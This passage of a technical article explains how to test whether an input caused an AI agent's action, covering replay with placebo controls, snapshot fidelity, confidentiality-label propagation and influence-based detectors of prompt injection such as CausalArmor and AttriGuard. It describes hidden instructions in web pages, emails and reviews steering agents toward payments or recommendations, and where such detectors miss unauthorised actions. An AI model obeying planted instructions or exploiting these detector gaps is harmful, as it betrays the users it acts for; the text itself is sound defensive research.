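Replaying the original refund at step 42 gave the agent another chance to write the email, which probably explains its three successes. Replaying step 43 repeated the faulty email. The individual scores are uncertain because each comes from only five continuations, and a split of 0 against 3 successes has a p-value of 0.17.

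The last-step rule that matches annotators' judgments so well does poorly here. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points when it could choose any step and 28.1 when it had to choose the last. A successful repair may not show where the failure began. Canale and Soulis point out that if an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40, correcting either step can make the run succeed. To find out whether a source caused an action, the manager has to replace the source and let the agent choose its actions freely.

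Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, shows that ranking steps by their effect takes many runs. At 172 decision points in simulated household tasks, the agent continued 16 times from its original action and 16 times from each of four alternatives. Zhang then repeated everything with new random seeds, for 27,520 continuations in total. In the second batch, only 3 of the 172 effects were distinguishable from zero. The effects measured in the two batches had a linear correlation of 0.74, which a few large effects can produce, but a rank correlation of only 0.33. Replay is therefore better suited to testing one suspected source than to ranking every step of a run.

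#### The credit check that seemed to matter

The credit check at step 6 showed that Harrow had filed its accounts late, and the assistant later ordered from Northgate. To test whether the late filing led to that order, the manager restores the run to the moment before the report arrives and substitutes a clean report in the same format. The assistant finishes the purchase 20 times and orders from Northgate in 9 of them. Since it chose Northgate in the original run, the late filing seems to have determined the order in 11 cases out of 20.

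The manager then runs the placebo by returning to the same moment, supplying the original report again, and letting the assistant finish another 20 times. It orders from Northgate in 10 of those runs. The estimated effect of the report is therefore 50% minus 45%, or 5 percentage points, so almost all of the apparent effect has disappeared. The assistant makes many choices after step 6, such as which prices to look up first, and the original run was one of the half that happen to end with Northgate.

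With twenty runs in each condition, the rough 95% interval for the difference is −26 to 36 points, so the report may still have had a moderate effect in either direction. If the assistant had chosen Northgate in 17 of the 20 placebo runs, the difference would have been 40 points, with a p-value of 0.019. When Shah's method replaces a tool result, it compares the new outcomes with the observed run, so it needs the same control, in which an identical copy replaces the result.

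### Whether the restored run is the same run

A snapshot can look complete and still lack something that affects later steps. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools fail at random, using a fixed script in place of a model. Each restored state had the same *hash* (a short fingerprint computed from its contents) as the saved one. The restored run differed from the original in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The snapshots left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which calls failed, and saving it removed every difference.

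Two common checks would have missed the problem. Five copies restored from one snapshot always agreed, because they all started from the same wrong position. The final grade also never changed, because the script retried each failed call until it worked. A model might instead try something else after a failed call.

In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) re-executed the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. Under the original settings, as far as they could reconstruct them, 42 runs matched the record in printed output, database changes and test results. When they reset the random number generator before every step, 68 runs matched. Most of this 26-run gap came from printed text about when login tokens expired, and it shrank to 4 runs when they left printed text out of the comparison. Ignoring the text is reasonable for recorded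 code, which runs the same way whatever it prints, but a live agent reads the text and may respond to it.

Even the strictest of these checks left some differences undetected. Liu and Lu reconstructed one run in two ways that both passed, then sent each the same password-reset request. They stored different reset codes because their random number generators were at different positions. Both codes were valid, so this difference may be harmless. A difference in login tokens had a clearer consequence. One reconstruction had used a single token throughout, and the other had used 20. After a script logged out of the current session, it could still use the first token to add a row to the app's playlist data in the reconstruction with 20 tokens, but not in the one with a single token.

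When an agent operates a computer through its screen, differences in timing can make its runs hard to replay. In *Lost in Recovery* (2026), replayed actions sometimes fell out of sync with the recording because the interface responded faster or slower. The researchers retried up to three times and excluded the runs they could not replay. Such exclusions can bias a result if the excluded runs differ from the rest.

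Exact replay may be impossible with a model that someone else hosts. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to one such service. They could compare four of the repeats, and none matched. All 34 calls matched on a server they controlled. With a hosted model, the manager therefore has to compare rates over many continuations.

### A checklist for a replay that supports a causal claim

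1. Name the source, the action to explain and the replacement before running anything. "The assistant sends an order to Northgate" is specific enough to count.
2. To measure the total effect, restore the run to the moment before the agent first reads the source. If the restore point is later, look for copies in notes, memory and databases, and describe the result as a direct effect.
3. Restore everything that later steps can depend on, including files, databases, saved memories, login sessions and the position of the random number generator. Use simulated tools for payments and messages.
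4. Continue the restored run without an edit and compare it with the original, or with a run rebuilt separately from the record. Two copies of one snapshot are not enough. Report how often the runs agree, and on what.
5. Change only the named source, and keep its format and length. Keep the model, its settings and the tools the same.
6. Run a placebo from the same point with the original source in place, and give it as many continuations as the edited version.
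7. Report the difference between the two rates with its interval, and the number of replays that failed or were left out.
8. If the difference is small, remove other sources that give the same information along with the first, and run both conditions again.

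## What a finding of influence does and does not justify

Suppose tests show that a confidential price list influenced an email that a company's AI assistant drafted. The company could restrict who receives the email, hold it for review or send it as usual. It needs a rule for choosing among these actions based on the measured influence, and a bad rule can lead to the wrong action even when the measurement is right.

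### Restricting outputs because of their inputs

Security systems often label data, for example as confidential or untrusted, and use the labels to decide where a text may go. The basic form of FIDES and *Flowsh* (2026), a newer command shell for agents, both give a reply every label in the model's context. One confidential review therefore makes the whole recommendation confidential, even if the review had no effect on it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes passing labels through language models as an open problem.

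Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, propose passing on only the labels of influential inputs:

1. The model answers from all the documents.
2. The software looks for the least restrictive label whose documents, on their own, keep that answer nearly as probable as the full set does. The operator sets how large a drop is acceptable.
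3. The model answers again from those documents only, and the system returns the new answer with the looser label.

Suppose the second review is confidential, the third is public, and both praise Northgate's punctuality. The model is about as likely to make the recommendation when given only the public reviews, so the system drops the confidential label. Redundancy hides influence from leave-one-out tests, but it is useful here because the system only has to check whether the public reviews are enough to produce the recommendation.

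The last step protects against mistakes in the second. If the software wrongly drops a label, the new answer may be worse, but it can't contain the restricted text because the model never received it. The choice of label may still reveal a little, since the software used all the documents to make it.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on 40 handwritten conversations with a tool-using assistant. A looser label was possible in 20 of them, and the method found it in 17 with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and in 19 with a 70-billion one. When the researchers asked the models which documents had mattered, they found it in 9 and 16. The "more than 85%" in the paper's abstract therefore comes from 20 conversations. On a larger set of questions about news articles, a looser label was possible for 647 answers, and the method found it for 57% with the smaller model and 39% with the larger.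 About 23% of the labels it loosened with the smaller model were looser than the original answer allowed. The results also depended heavily on the permitted drop in probability, and the best setting differed between the two larger datasets.

A more recent system needs only one pass through the model. In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) record the model's attention to each input and train a classifier to recognise which inputs the output uses. They then set a threshold on the classifier's score to limit how often the system misses a used input. For a 1% limit, the software could take one used input from each of 999 programs and set the threshold at the tenth-lowest score. A used input from a new program of the same kind then has at most a 1% chance of scoring below the threshold.

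In a test with an agent, Sightline removed half of the needless labels and missed 3.9% of the needed ones, within its limit of 5%. When the researchers added two extra copies of an input's content, Sightline's AUROC stayed at 0.99 or above, while leave-one-out's fell to between 0.54 and 0.69. But Sightline leaves the original output in place, so restricted content may get out when it misses a label. The limit on misses is also an average, measured against labels from AI models that read each prompt and output, and nobody checked those labels by removing the inputs.

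### Comparing the user's support with outside support

Influence scores can also help to detect hidden instructions in the web pages and emails an agent reads. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, reason that an agent's actions should depend mainly on what the user asked for. When the agent proposes an action that could do harm, such as sending money, a smaller model computes a leave-one-out score for the user's request and for each tool result. It divides each score by the number of tokens in the agent's output and flags a tool result if

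support from the tool result > support from the user's request − τ

The margin τ (tau) is zero by default, and a higher value flags more results. Each score is the drop in the output's log-probability when an input is removed, divided by the number of tokens in the output. For a 20-token output, if removing the request lowers the log-probability by 30 and removing a web page lowers it by 8, the scores are 1.5 and 0.4, so the system does not flag the page. If the drops are 4 and 30, the scores are 0.2 and 1.5, so the system flags the page. A flag makes the agent choose again rather than blocking the action. Before the agent does so, another model removes any instructions from the flagged text, and the software hides the agent's later reasoning.

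In one test, an attacker adapted the hidden instructions to the conversation. With Gemini 3 Pro as the agent, the CausalArmor defence reduced the share of successful attacks from 88.9% to 3.7%. With the defence, the agent completed 71.0% of ordinary tasks, down from 73.6%, and took 38% longer. Kim and colleagues advise against using CausalArmor as the only safeguard.

The reasoning behind CausalArmor fails when users leave details to the agent. If the manager writes "pay Northgate's invoice", the agent has to look up the account number, so the payment depends on a tool result even though the manager asked for it. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain et al., 2026) examined 29 harmless decisions from benchmark tasks. The user's request had more influence than the tool results in 75% of decisions where the user had supplied the necessary detail, but in only 17% of those where the agent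 had to find it.

### The same action with one detail from a different source

Those 29 decisions came from different tasks, so Ahad and colleagues also built 24 matched cases, six each for sending money, sending email, adding someone to a calendar event and adding someone to a Slack workspace. In one version of a payment, the user asks the agent to pay Alice and gives her account number. In another, the user names Alice and a legitimate tool returns the same number. The user's permission and the payment are the same in both versions. For comparison, they also scored a payment to Mallory, whom the user had not chosen.

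The score, like CausalArmor's, is the user's support minus the outside support, so a lower score looks more like an attack. Moving the detail from the user to the tool lowered the score in all 24 cases, by an average of 1.18 with a Llama model as the scorer and 1.01 with a Gemma model. Unauthorised actions scored lower still, by a further 0.53 and 0.46 on average. The harmless change therefore moved the score more on average than the change to an unauthorised action did. This was true in 23 of the 24 cases with Llama but only 14 with Gemma, so the Gemma average is a weaker guide to individual cases.

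The score measured influence correctly. Almost all of the shift (99.7% with Llama and 96.4% with Gemma) came from the detail that had changed source. The error would be to treat that shift as evidence of an attack. Ahad and colleagues tried every possible threshold and found none that cleanly separated authorised from unauthorised actions:

| Scoring model | Threshold | Authorised actions flagged | Unauthorised actions flagged |
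|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Zero | 62.5% | 75.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Low enough to avoid every false flag | 0% | 25.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Zero | 72.9% | 91.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Low enough to avoid every false flag | 0% | 37.5% |

Avoiding every false flag therefore left 75% of the unauthorised actions unflagged with Llama and 62.5% with Gemma.

These miss rates may be higher than they would be in real attacks. The researchers supplied the unauthorised actions and scored them, whereas in a successful attack the outside text has led the agent to act, so it probably has more influence. They also reconstructed CausalArmor's score from the published description because its code was not available. The 24 cases don't show how often users leave such details to tools.

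CausalArmor can raise these false flags and still lose few completed tasks, because a flag only triggers cleaning. In a separate check on 26 harmless decisions, the reconstructed defence activated for 18 and spent about 2.4 seconds cleaning text each time. False flags do more harm in a system that blocks actions. Ahad and colleagues ran one such system, AttriGuard, on 14 tasks with conflicting outside text. It reduced unauthorised outcomes from 17 of 70 runs to 2 of 70, but in all nine runs where it blocked an action the user had authorised, the user did not get the authorised result.

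### What the decision needs besides the score

To decide whether to allow a payment, the company has to know who was entitled to choose the recipient, which depends on rules that people make. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes giving each instruction an authority level, which the model uses when instructions from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. An instruction's level does not depend on how strongly it affects the output.

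The company could require the recipient of a payment to come from the manager's request, the amount from the invoice and the account number from the supplier database. Influence tests can help check these rules. In a simulation, the manager could change the account number in the database and see whether the payment uses the new one. If the payment instead uses a number from an email, the company has grounds to stop it, even if the manager's request had the most influence on the payment as a whole.

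Advice needs a different rule. The manager asked the assistant to weigh the reviews, so a large effect from the fourth review may be what the manager wanted. The same effect would be a problem if it came from a line in that review telling AI assistants what to recommend. Removing only that line would show whether it caused the effect. Even if the line had no effect on this run, the manager should delete it because it might affect the next one.

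### When real cases are rare

Like a judge's "yes", a flag is weaker evidence when few of the checked actions are real cases. Suppose a company checks 10,000 actions and outside text influenced 100 of them. With the rates that Cai and colleagues measured for NeuroTaint on TaintBench (93.5% recall and 8% false alarms), the detector flags about 94 of the 100 and 792 of the other 9,900, so only about 11% of its flags are right. In general,

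precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ [base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate]

where the *base rate* is the share of checked actions that are real cases.

| Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 92% |
| 10% | 56% |
| 1% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 1% |

Even a correct flag shows only that an input influenced an action. If nine in ten influenced actions are legitimate, such as looking up an account number, then at a 1% base rate only about 1% of all flags mark an unauthorised action.

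The false alarm rate may also differ in practice, because NeuroTaint's false alarms came mostly from scenarios in which the source and output shared a topic. At a base rate of 1%, its precision would be about 1% if all the company's uninfluenced actions resembled those scenarios, and about 63% if they all resembled the 180 easiest ones.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured both effects. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but if 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 0.076, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. Precision ranged from 0.039 to 0.117 depending on how difficult the harmless sessions were. AUROC does not depend on the base rate, so it can't show the effect of rarity. In the eleven published evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues reviewed, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to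 86% of the test samples. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports a similar drop for a detector of planted instructions, from a precision of 0.893 when one input in ten contained such an instruction to 0.070 when one in a thousand did.

With a base rate of 1%, cutting the false alarm rate of Cai and colleagues' detector from 8% to 0.9% would raise its precision from 10.6% to about 50%. Finding every real case would raise it only to 11.2%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests another remedy, checking only high-value decisions, where real cases may be more common.

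The company could also rerun the flagged actions without the suspect text. Suppose this second test confirms 80% of the real cases and 5% of the false alarms, and its errors are unrelated to the detector's. About 75 real cases and 40 false alarms remain, so precision rises to 65%. But the company now misses about 25 of the 100 real cases instead of 6.

Low precision can be acceptable if misses do enough harm. By the rule for warnings about citations, flags that are right 11% of the time are worthwhile only if a miss does at least 8.5 times as much harm as a false flag. That may well be true for a large payment, which the company can hold until someone confirms it by telephone, but it probably isn't for routine emails, which the company would block.

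### How to report a verdict

A verdict should name the source, the comparison, the size of the effect, its interval and what nobody tested. For the fourth review, the manager could write:

> Replacing the fourth review with a neutral one of the same length reduced Northgate recommendations from 14 of 20 runs to 6 of 20. The difference is 40 percentage points, with a rough 95% interval of 12 to 68. We chose this review before testing. We did not test the other reviews, combinations of reviews or other versions of the model. We have not checked whether the fire happened.

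The manager says what replaced the review because deleting it might have had a different effect. The manager also states the verdict as a change in a rate, because two sets of runs can't show whether the original reply depended on the review.

A negative result needs the same detail. In the credit check on Harrow, the estimated effect was 5 percentage points, with an interval of −26 to 36, so the manager could report only that the test was too small to rule out a moderate effect, not that there was no influence. The manager should also report whether the late filing appeared anywhere else in the assistant's context, since another copy could have kept the result the same.

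If the verdict comes from a detector, the report should give its threshold, its recall and its false alarm rate for each kind of harmless case. Abbasi and colleagues recommend stating precision at several base rates, and *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* advises using a plausible range of rates because the true rate is seldom known. If the verdict comes from a model's judgement, the report should call it a prediction and give the judge's error rates on similar cases that someone has rerun.

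The manager should record the decision separately, along with the rule behind it. For example: "We kept the recommendation because we had asked the assistant to weigh the reviews, and Harrow has confirmed the fire." A colleague who thinks the fire should not count against Harrow can then challenge the rule without disputing the measurement.
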